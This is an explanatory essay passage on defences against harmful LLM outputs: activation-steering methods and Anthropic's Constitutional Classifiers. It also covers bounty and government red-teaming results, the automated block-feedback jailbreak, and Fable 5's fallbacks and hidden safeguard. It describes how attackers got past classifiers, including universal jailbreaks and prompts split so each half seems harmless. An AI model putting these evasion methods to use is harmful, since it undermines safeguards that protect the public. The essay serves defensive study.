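BarrierSteer stopped nearly all static attacks on all four models, but its protection against adaptive attacks ranged from excellent on Llama-2 to doubtful on Gemma. The Gemma result had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points between training runs. It also depended on the strength of the correction, α. The paper gives α = 0.01 as its main setting, but the figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama-2 match its results for α = 0.1. At 0.01, adaptive attacks on Gemma succeeded 73% of the time, slightly more often than without a defence.

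SaP did much worse here than in its developers' tests. Adaptive attacks on it succeeded 63% to 76% of the time, about as often as on undefended models. One likely reason is that Tran and colleagues tested only on harmful requests absent from training. The polytope may fit the particular requests in its training data better than it fits harmful requests in general.

BarrierSteer barely changed general knowledge scores but cut Qwen's mathematics score almost in half. SaP and two simpler steering methods caused nearly the same drop, and reducing BarrierSteer's strength tenfold did not help, so the cause may be something these methods share rather than the size of the correction.

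Stronger corrections stopped more adaptive attacks but made the model less useful. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 on Ministral cut adaptive attack success from 19.6% to 11.3%, but the mathematics score fell from 62.6% to 10.3% and over-refusal rose from 21.0% to 68.3%. At that strength, the model refused most harmless questions that sound dangerous, so the correction had the same main drawback as a blocker.

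### One detector with three corrections

Tran and colleagues also tested whether BarrierSteer's success came from its detector or its correction. On Gemma, they used the learned barriers to detect unsafe activations and varied only the correction. One alternative added a fixed vector, the average safe activation minus the average unsafe one. The other removed the activation's component along that vector.

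| Response to a flag | Static attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 19.50% |
| Add a fixed vector | 18.17% |
| Remove a fixed direction | 12.50% |
| BarrierSteer | 0.00% |

The correction clearly matters, since the same detector achieved little when paired with a fixed vector. But the two alternatives were already weak without a detector. When Tran and colleagues applied them to every token, attack success was 19.00% and 13.61%, so adding a detector could hardly have made them competitive.

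The table does not include a blocker that uses BarrierSteer's detector, but one that replaced each flagged answer with a refusal would also have scored 0.00%. BarrierSteer changes nothing until the detector flags a token, and the model always picked its most likely next token, so an answer with no flags would be identical to the undefended one. Since no attack succeeded against BarrierSteer, the detector must have flagged every answer that would otherwise have been harmful.

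The case for BarrierSteer over blocking therefore depends on whether its corrected answers are more useful than refusals. This experiment measured only attack success. The main tests show that Gemma kept its scores on ordinary questions, but they don't show how often the detector flagged those questions or what the model wrote after a correction. An incoherent answer to a harmful request would count as a successful defence, as it did for circuit breakers. In a better test, people would rate the corrected answers to harmless requests that the detector had flagged, and compare them with the refusals a blocker would give.

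### What the guarantee covers

Tran and colleagues prove that a correction keeps an activation inside the learned safe region if it is already there and moves it closer if it is outside. Each correction multiplies the distance outside, as measured by the merged score B, by at most e^(−α). With α = 0.1, the distance shrinks by at least about 10% per correction, so halving it could take seven corrections. The proof assumes that the barriers are smooth and that a simple local model describes how activations change from one token to the next.

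The guarantee applies to the learned score, which is only an estimate of harm. If the barrier gives a positive, or safe, score to an activation that leads to dangerous text, BarrierSteer leaves it unchanged. The training labels are also rough, because every token in a harmful answer counts as unsafe, including those in a harmless opening sentence. The correction acts at layer 20, so later layers can still produce harmful text from an activation that was scored as safe there. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the method provides no worst-case guarantee about what the model writes.

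The adaptive attacks on Gemma show how large this gap can be. They may have succeeded by reaching harmful states that the barriers scored as safe, or by triggering corrections that left the harm in place. The results do not distinguish between these or show how many of the attacks a blocker using the same barriers would have stopped. Tran and colleagues leave to future work stronger attacks that optimise the prompt and the steering response together.

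Developers can extend the safe region by training a barrier for each type of harm and merging the barriers. Tran and colleagues did this for 14 categories of harm on Qwen. Without a defence, 22.8% of answers were harmful. A barrier trained on one category lowered this to 4.7% on average across all 14, and merging the barriers lowered it to 0.9%. When the barriers had flat boundaries instead of curved ones, merging them lowered it to 2.9%.

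This looks much better than the poor transfer of circuit breakers trained on narrow categories, but the corrections were very strong. The test used α = 1, and at that strength Qwen refused 77% of harmless XSTest questions in the main experiments. It also used κ = 0.01. At that setting, merging 14 barriers that each score zero gives a score of about −264, so a flagged token can require a huge correction. The test reported only the rate of harmful answers, so it does not show whether the model remained useful.

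### Deciding when to intervene

A correction applied at the wrong time can do more harm than a refusal. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examined the detectors, or gates, that turn steering on. CAST, an earlier method, steers a model towards refusal when a score from one layer passes a threshold. On Llama-3.1-8B, its gate fired on many harmless mathematics questions, and the model's GSM8K score fell from 74.6% to 0.4%. The score of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 82.9% to 1.1%. Another gate, Latent Guard, which compares each prompt with typical harmful and harmless examples, missed many harmful prompts.

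ALTSTEER's gate measures how closely a prompt's activations match a refusal direction, averaged over all L layers:

s(x) = (1/L) × [cos(h¹(x),v¹) + … + cos(hᴸ(x),vᴸ)].

Here hˡ(x) is the activation at layer l for the final token of prompt x, and cos is the cosine similarity. Kwon and colleagues computed vˡ by taking the average activation for harmful prompts that the model refused and subtracting the average for harmful prompts that it answered. Steering begins when s(x) is above zero. The gate therefore detects whether the model is inclined to refuse, not whether the request is harmful, so it could miss a jailbreak that suppresses this inclination.

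The gate caught 76.5% of harmful prompts on Llama and 80.6% on Qwen. Of the prompts it flagged, 95.9% on Llama and 98.9% on Qwen were harmful, but about 39% of all the test prompts were harmful. The Llama figures imply that the gate flagged about 2% of harmless prompts. If harmful prompts were as rare as the first section reports, almost all its flags would be false alarms.

ALTSTEER is designed to produce answers that are more useful than bare refusals. It adds two vectors to each activation, one that encourages refusal and one that encourages an explanation or a safe alternative. The refusal vector starts strong and weakens as the answer continues, while the other vector strengthens. ALTSTEER steers activations in fixed directions rather than projecting them, but Kwon and colleagues measured what it produced in place of a harmful answer.

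On Llama, ALTSTEER raised the share of responses to harmful requests that offered a safe alternative from 22.4% to 61.1%. But among responses that offered any alternative, the share that also contained harmful details rose from 8.6% to 18.0%, so responses with both grew from about 2% to 13% of all responses to harmful requests. On Qwen, which already offered alternatives to most harmful requests, the share of responses with a safe alternative fell slightly, from 84.3% to 83.1%. ALTSTEER barely changed either model's mathematics score, so its gate avoided the damage that CAST caused.

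### Choosing between refusal and recovery

*NeuroArmor* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives each prompt its own safe region, whereas SaP and BarrierSteer use the same region for all prompts. It generates three safe variants of every prompt, such as a question about the risks of the same topic or a request for a lawful alternative. It then compares the prompt's activation with those of the variants and flags the prompt if the difference is large. If a flagged prompt appears malicious, the system steers it towards refusal. It steers a borderline harmless one towards a helpful answer.

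On Llama-3-8B, NeuroArmor cut the share of malicious prompts that got past refusal from 41.56% to 1.57%. An automated judge found usable harmful content in 0.87% of responses, down from 25.66%. Refusals of harmless prompts also fell, from 30.26% to 22.05%. This is an advantage over adding a blocker, which cannot reduce refusals that the model already makes. However, NeuroArmor still refused 47.76% of the hardest borderline prompts.

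The choice between the two responses was essential. When Lin and colleagues removed it and moved every activation towards the safe variants, no attack succeeded, but the model also refused every harmless prompt. When they kept the choice but replaced the variants with one general safety direction, 23.48% of attacks succeeded and false refusals rose to 35.29%.

NeuroArmor also relies on fixed templates and a list of warning words when it has no stored variants for a prompt. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully separated the effects of the templates and thresholds from those of the activations. They also report that attackers who accounted for the detector regained some success, so the 1.57% figure applies only to static attacks.

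## Constitutional Classifiers: blocking in a deployed system

Researchers tested most of the corrections described so far on small open models, and often only with static attacks. Blocking has a stronger record in practice. Anthropic runs blocking classifiers on its more capable Claude models and has offered large rewards to outsiders who get past them.

Constitutional Classifiers block only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. This narrow scope suits blocking because few ordinary conversations come near these subjects. Other dangers need their own classifiers, such as those for cyberattacks that Anthropic mentions in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

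### From written rules to a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first system, which starts from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about which content to allow and which to block. For example, the rules on chemical weapons allow explanations of high-school chemistry but block content about acquiring restricted chemicals. The list of allowed content is meant to limit over-refusal.

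A language model without safety training then writes requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Sharma and colleagues create more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and applying known jailbreak styles, and they mix in ordinary harmless text. When a new danger appears, they can add a rule and generate new examples. This makes it easier to fill training gaps like those that weakened narrowly trained circuit breakers, provided someone thinks of the danger first.

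The system uses two classifiers, both language models trained on this data. The input classifier checks the prompt. The output classifier checks the response as the model generates it, and after each token it estimates the probability that the whole response will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the response.

One high estimate is enough to end an answer, and the system cannot take that decision back. Training gradually takes this into account by using the prediction

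pₜ = (1 − ω)sₜ + ω max(s₁, …, sₜ),

where sₜ is the estimate at token t and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Suppose the first three estimates are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. At ω = 0, the prediction at the third token is 0.1. At ω = 1, it is 0.7, since a system with a threshold of 0.5 would already have stopped. Sharma and colleagues do not start with ω = 1 because training then adjusts only the highest estimate, which can make it unstable.

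The first Constitutional Classifiers prototype put robustness ahead of everything else. About 183 people attacked it for an estimated 4,700 hours, trying to get answers to ten CBRN questions. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype would also have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, which made it impractical to deploy.

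An improved version with rules on chemical weapons was much more practical. According to Anthropic, it cut the success rate of a set of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. With the broader CBRN rules, the improved method had a false positive rate of about 1.74%, so the small increase in refusals depended partly on the narrower subject. Anthropic also reports that one participant in a bounty programme for this generation of classifiers found a universal jailbreak.

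Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to argue that imperfect blocking can still prevent much harm. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert needs good instructions for all of them. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting one at all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The calculation assumes that success at each step is independent of success at the others. A universal jailbreak breaks that assumption because it works on nearly every question, which is why Anthropic's tests concentrate on this kind of jailbreak.

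### Reading both sides of the exchange

In the first system, the input classifier did not read the answer and the output classifier did not read the prompt, so an attacker could look for exchanges in which the prompt and the answer each seemed harmless alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that such attacks worked, although they made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's capability even less.

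Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It scores the prompt, then scores the prompt and the answer so far after each new batch of tokens. This needed no new training method, because the existing input classifier also worked well when given whole exchanges. However, it was larger than the old output classifier and had to process every answer, so the safeguard used about 50% more compute.

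### Why the first stage can flag so often

Cunningham and colleagues used a cascade to reduce compute. A classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, which uses more compute and makes the decision.

A false positive at the first stage of a cascade only triggers a second check, which the user never notices, whereas every false positive in a single-stage blocker is a refusal. The first stage's threshold can therefore be low, and it has to be, because a harmful exchange that the first stage misses never reaches the second.

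In the first version of the cascade, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If running the large classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes 1/3 + 0.10, or about 0.43 units. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, so the next step was to replace it with something that used less compute.

The replacement was a linear probe on the guarded model's activations. For a 27-billion-parameter open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. Because the first stage needs so little computation, almost all the remaining computation goes to the exchanges that the probe escalates.

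Cunningham and colleagues measured this on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a shadow deployment where the system scored requests without acting on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, so the relative compute was about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the first cascade's. The second stage would have refused 0.05% of all traffic, so the system would still have answered more than 99% of the requests the probe flagged. Anthropic estimates that the safeguard would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

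This refusal rate is half the 0.1% false-positive rate of the imaginary detector in the first section. Even so, if 100 of the million requests were harmful and the system caught them all, 400 of its 500 refusals would be mistakes. Those mistakes probably affect mostly people who work in biology and chemistry. Sharma and colleagues saw a larger rise in false positives on chemistry questions than on general traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

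### Training the probe

Unlike the single-layer probes in the circuit-breaker experiments, Cunningham and colleagues' probe reads every layer and combines evidence from neighbouring tokens.

The probe gives each token a score called a logit. A logit of 0 corresponds to a 50% probability of harm, and higher logits correspond to higher probabilities. During training, the probe averages the logits of the latest 16 tokens. If 15 of them have a logit of −2 and one has a logit of 8, the average is about −1.4, so the single spike does not raise an alarm. In use, the system instead keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

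The training labels create another difficulty. Each label describes a whole exchange, but a harmful answer often has a harmless opening. If training pushed the probe to flag every token in harmful exchanges, the probe would learn to be suspicious of ordinary introductions. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at token t by

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ),

where z̄ₜ is the averaged logit and τ controls how strongly the highest values dominate (here τ is not a safety threshold). They set τ to 1. If an exchange has averaged logits of −2, 0 and 3, the weights are about 0.6%, 4.7% and 94.7%.

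In a harmful exchange, training therefore focuses on the part the probe scores as most likely to be harmful and gives almost no weight to the harmless opening. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets nearly all the weight, so training penalises it heavily. This matches how the safeguard works, since one false alarm can spoil an entire answer.

On about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, almost as few as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two also made different mistakes, so combining them worked better than either alone. For escalated exchanges, the final system computes

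final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit.

If the probe's logit is 3 and the classifier's is −4, the final score is 0.55 × 3 + 0.45 × (−4) = −0.15. The classifier's evidence that the exchange is harmless narrowly outweighs the probe's evidence that it is harmful. An attacker has to lower either the probe's score enough to avoid escalation or the combined score enough to avoid being blocked.

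Those stored attacks were static, and no conversation in the test was longer than 20,000 tokens. Length matters because probes trained on short texts generalise poorly to long ones, as Kramár and colleagues found with the probes they built for Gemini.

### What paid attackers found

Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems through a bounty programme. Participants tried to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight CBRN questions. A language model graded each answer against a list of details taken from an unguarded model's answers. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score, and an attack that succeeded on more than five questions was classed as a high-risk vulnerability. The top reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the round.

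Some systems received many more attempts than others, so the fairest comparison is the number of vulnerabilities per thousand queries. The 95% intervals below assume that discoveries follow a Poisson distribution, in which every query has the same small chance of revealing a vulnerability.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand | 95% interval | Relative cost | Traffic refused |
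|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last system had the lowest rate, and Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust of the four. But that rate is based on only one discovery, which is very little evidence. The interval for the rate runs from 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand and covers most of the oldest system's interval.

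The newest system received 22% of the two systems' combined queries. If both were equally vulnerable, each of the 14 vulnerabilities would have had a 22% chance of being found in the newest system, and the chance of finding at most one there would be about 15%. The result suggests that the newest system is less vulnerable, but luck could easily explain it.

The evidence that reading whole exchanges helps is somewhat stronger. The three systems that do this had a combined 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were as vulnerable as the oldest system, the chance of finding so few would be a little under 5%. The data are not enough to rank the three against one another.

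Even these calculations understate the uncertainty. Queries are not independent trials, since one skilled person may send thousands of them while developing a single attack. The rules also changed between systems. For the last two, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with grading lists, and raised the rewards for universal attacks while lowering those for partial ones. The practice material should have made attacks easier to find, but the lower rewards may have discouraged people from reporting attacks that worked on only six or seven questions.

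Participants found four universal jailbreaks (attacks that worked on all eight questions) against the oldest system and one against the exchange classifier. They found none against the two-stage cascade or the final system, despite spending more than 1,700 hours on the final system. However, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks against the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools, according to a footnote in the paper. A bounty's failure to produce a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists, because a bounty measures only what its participants can do in the time they are willing to spend.

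The savings in compute are much clearer than the gains in robustness. The final system uses 3.5% as much compute as the oldest one. Refusals fell from 0.073% of traffic with the oldest system in this comparison to 0.05% with the final one, which refused slightly more than the two systems before it. Anthropic reports a larger drop of 87% because it compares the final system with the 0.38% refusal rate of 2025.

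### What a block tells an attacker

The participants in these programmes were adaptive attackers, though in a weaker sense than those who defeated the image purifiers. They could revise failed attempts, and Sharma and colleagues told them how the prototype was designed and which of their submitted answers had passed. But they could not compute gradients, because they had no access to the weights of the model or the classifiers.

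This makes it hard to compare the robustness of Constitutional Classifiers with that of BarrierSteer or SaP. The adaptive attacks on BarrierSteer and SaP were automated, while most of the attacks on Constitutional Classifiers came from people working through a commercial service. Attacks through a service are closer to what a company faces as long as its model's weights stay secret, but a low success rate for them is little evidence of robustness against an attacker who has stolen the weights.

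An attacker without the weights mainly learns whether the system blocked each attempt, and more detailed feedback helps a great deal. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how Anthropic gave the classifiers' scores and design documents to two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Their testers found several universal jailbreaks. One led Anthropic to restructure the safeguard, because patching only that attack would have left the underlying weakness in place.

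In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks for both Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The attack's only feedback from the classifiers was whether they had blocked each attempt. It raised the average score on harmful biology questions from 0% to 25.5% against Constitutional Classifiers, and to 68% with some further prompting. The score reached 75.6% against OpenAI's classifier. UK AISI notes that the attack took months to develop and that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers.

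Both companies developed countermeasures before the publication. But three months later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested the same attack on three Claude models protected by the latest deployed classifier, using 25 harmful biology prompts. Between 92% and 100% of the attempts got past the classifier, and the models lost less than 5% of their capability. Cunningham and colleagues had feared this kind of attack when they noticed how much the loss of capability varied. The result also weakens the argument that a jailbreak that evades the classifier will usually spoil the model's answers.

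### Blocked attempts as evidence

Refusal rates can also help an operator identify attackers. Ordinary users of the final system would have about one request in 2,000 refused. To separate real attackers from people using the bounty programme for free access, Cunningham and colleagues counted only accounts with a refusal rate above 5%, which is 100 times higher. An operator could apply a similar rule to its customers, although a biologist with many legitimate questions might also exceed the threshold.

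The automated attack needed hundreds of thousands of queries, and UK AISI ran it from accounts exempt from bans. On a normal account, repeated flags would probably have ended the attack. UK AISI therefore recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions, since a better classifier that evaluates each exchange separately may not be enough. The 92% to 100% result doesn't measure the effect of such monitoring, because it comes from scoring each exchange separately. An attacker who spreads attempts over many accounts would be harder to spot.

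It is unclear how much of this monitoring Anthropic does. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month as the UK AISI attack, states that the company had given less priority to checking conversations after they end (offline monitoring) because it had not found the results actionable enough. The published version leaves out some safeguards for security reasons, so Anthropic may track attackers in other ways.

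According to the same report, more than 100 people a month attack the classifiers through a bounty programme that pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public since May 2025. People had found some privately, and Anthropic took longer to fix them than it had hoped.

Other official tests suggest that safeguards across the industry are getting harder to beat but can still be beaten. According to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025), UK AISI got past every system it tested, but the time it needed to find a universal jailbreak had grown about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

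### Exemptions and gaps in coverage

A developer can reduce a blocker's worst false positives by exempting people who need the blocked information for their work. In February 2026, Anthropic allowed one large life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions and exempted a few hundred other people after vetting them by hand. It also offered models without the classifiers on US government networks for secret work. Exemptions help scientists without loosening the threshold for everyone else, but an attacker who steals an exempt account can use the model without a classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic also retrained the classifier on Claude Fable 5 to flag fewer harmless biology requests.

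In the first prototype's bounty programme, a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made one report seem to contain a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that such bugs can be as effective as a jailbreak, and that developers must test the entire system as well as the classifier.

A much larger failure came to light in August 2026. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic, so there was no log in which anyone could have noticed that refusals were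 missing. Anthropic's February report describes sending identical test prompts to its own service and two cloud platforms to confirm that the classifiers worked on each, but those checks did not reveal the gap.

Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message people had sent on these platforms, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. The review therefore found few unexplained cases, though it relied on another model's judgement. The classifiers did not score this traffic for 11 months, so their error rates do not apply to it.

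## What users get in place of a refusal

Blocking does not have to end in a refusal. When a classifier flags a request, the system can stop its strongest model and have a less capable fallback model answer instead. Developers can also train a model to give only the safe part of an answer. Like correction, both methods give the user something useful, but neither projects an activation into a safe region.

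### How Claude Fable 5 hands over a request

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which is available only to vetted partners, but with extra safeguards. Classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and frontier AI development. They also look for distillation, the use of a model's answers to train a competing model. The cyber safeguard uses a probe followed by a larger classifier, like the final system in the previous section.

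At launch, Anthropic's apps sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model. Opus has its own safeguards, so it could also refuse.

The fallback to Opus 4.8 removes only the extra help that Fable would have given, so the answer can still be harmful. The arrangement is safer because Opus was already available to the public, and an attacker who triggers the fallback gets nothing they could not have requested from Opus directly.

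That extra help can be large. ExploitBench measures how many stages of an attack on browser software a model can complete. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 completed 78% and Opus 4.8 completed 40%. Fable's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts at these tasks, but only after an average of 27 turns, so the stronger model can do some work before the handover. Anthropic still concludes that Fable performs nearly identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks.

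Nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in that test. Anthropic reported at launch that people who did try, in an external bounty programme, found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. An outside partner sent Fable harmful single-message cyber requests, and Fable complied with none of them, even when the partner added any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. But those techniques were static attacks, and earlier sections showed that resisting static attacks is weak evidence of robustness.

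### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic sets the threshold for Fable's classifiers so that a request must look clearly safe to get through. As a result, the classifiers act on many requests that Anthropic considers probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin.

Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
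| High-risk dual use | Authorised test attacks, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a margin |
| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, fixing known flaws | Allow, though the margin catches some |

Dual use means attackers and defenders need the same help. A company that hires security testers wants them to do much of what a criminal would do, and it may be impossible to tell from the text of a request whether a tester or a criminal wrote it.

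The margin also limits the damage from weaker jailbreaks. An attack that moves the boundary slightly may unlock only requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic argues that this happened in June 2026, when Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an attack. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models could do the same.

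After learning of the report, the US government still placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced Fable's return on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

That figure covers one known technique, not adapted versions of it. The new classifier closed a gap that Anthropic considered minor, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so more programmers got a weaker model.

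### What the false positives cost

Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. An individual user's experience could differ greatly from this average, because most sessions have nothing to do with the restricted subjects. Most requests about biology and chemistry triggered a fallback, so a biologist would have seen them constantly.

The share is also much higher than the 0.05% of traffic that the final system in the previous section would have refused. The figures use different units, since one session can contain many requests, but Fable's safeguards clearly interrupt far more ordinary work. Anthropic could accept this partly because users still get an answer from Opus after each interruption.

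The safeguards quickly drew complaints. The day after the launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Fable soon answered the same question normally. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

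Independent tests show how much a system's response to a flagged question matters. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The drop implies that the safeguards flagged roughly two-fifths of the questions. A developer who has not set up a fallback gets no answer to those questions.

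With a fallback, the loss is smaller. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The overall pass rate was 22.0%, which implies that Opus took over about 15% of the tasks. If the system had refused those tasks instead, the overall pass rate would have been about 19.3%, so the fallback prevented most of the loss that refusals would have caused.

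Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line programming, suggest that handing a task to another model can lower performance by more than the gap between the two models' scores. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. Fable's safeguards handed 20.9% of its trials to Opus. If each of those trials had lost only the average gap between Mythos and Opus, 5.3 points, Fable would have scored about 1.1 points below Mythos instead of 3.7.

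The flagged tasks may be the ones where Mythos has its largest lead, or changing models partway through may disrupt the work. Chance could also explain part of the difference, since Mythos's score comes from only 445 trials. On SWE-bench Pro, another programming test, Fable scored 80.0% and Mythos 80.3%, so the safeguards barely lowered the score there.

### The narrower biology classifier

Anthropic deliberately launched Fable with a safeguard that blocked almost all biology queries. It explained in August 2026 that building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

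The company then rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the changes cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. People could now ask Fable about symptoms, lab results and biology lessons with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

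An 85% drop in fallbacks does not by itself show that the classifier became more accurate, because raising its threshold would also reduce them. Anthropic reports that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but the rate at which it misses such requests would be better evidence.

The number of false positives also depends on what the company intends to block. By September 2026, Anthropic listed biology among the categories where it measured few false positives. But its policy is to block dual-use research, so when a legitimate drug developer's question is flagged and gets a weaker answer, Anthropic probably counts that as a correct decision.

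### What the notice tells a user or developer

In the apps, users see a message that the model has changed and a label showing which model wrote the answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, so one false positive can affect every later answer. Switching back may not help, because the flagged request remains in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. The user may have to edit that request.

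The notice can also puzzle users, because the classifiers check everything the model reads. A file, search result or stored memory can cause a switch even if nothing the user typed was suspicious.

Users can turn off a setting called "Switch models when a message is flagged". A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can rewrite the request or send it to a weaker model. This replaces the automatic fallback with ordinary blocking, which may suit someone who would rather reword a question than get a weaker answer.

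Developers who reach Fable through the API, the interface that connects their software to the model, get a refusal by default. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the API reports a refusal as a successful request, not an error, and usually attaches one of five codes:

| Code | Subject |
|---|---|
| `cyber` | Cyberattacks |
| `bio` | Biological harm |
| `frontier_llm` | Development of competing AI models |
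| `reasoning_extraction` | Attempts to make the model reproduce its internal reasoning |
| `general_harms` | Other violations of the usage policy |

A developer can ask the API to retry refused requests on a fallback model. The response names the model that answered and usually marks the point where it took over. If a classifier stops a streamed answer partway through, the fallback model continues from the text already sent.

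For about an hour after a fallback, the API can send later requests in the same conversation straight to the weaker model. These answers contain no handover marker because the requests skip Fable, but the response still records which model answered. According to the launch-day guide, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a stream also contained no event announcing the switch if the classifier acted before the answer began. The current documentation describes a marker at the start.

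In both cases, a developer could identify the model from the response. People using the developer's product can do so only if the developer displays that information.

Anthropic has since extended visible fallbacks to other models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 passes some cyber requests to Opus 4.8, while the more capable Opus 5.5 also passes dual-use biology requests to Opus 5. A model can therefore be the safe fallback for a stronger one and still need a fallback itself. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 both block outright any attempts to extract their internal reasoning.

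### The safeguard that acted without notice

One of Fable's original safeguards was invisible to users. In its launch announcement, Anthropic listed three subjects that would trigger a fallback and promised to tell users each time this happened. The announcement did not mention a fourth subject, frontier AI development, which appeared in the 319-page system card.

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage that Anthropic has since replaced. According to that passage, when Fable received requests about building frontier AI models, the system would make it less effective rather than fall back to another model. It would do this by changing the prompt, steering Fable's activations or applying small trained additions to its weights, and these safeguards "will not be visible to the user".

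*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the hidden safeguard as a switch to a less capable model, but the original text rules this out. The current system card also confirms that Anthropic launched the first version, and that it modified Claude's capabilities while it ran.

This is a rare example of a company applying methods like those in the earlier sections on activations to a widely available product. It was not full correction, though, because it aimed to give worse help rather than to find a nearby answer that was both safe and useful.

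Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It said it was concerned that Fable could speed up AI development at companies with weaker safeguards.

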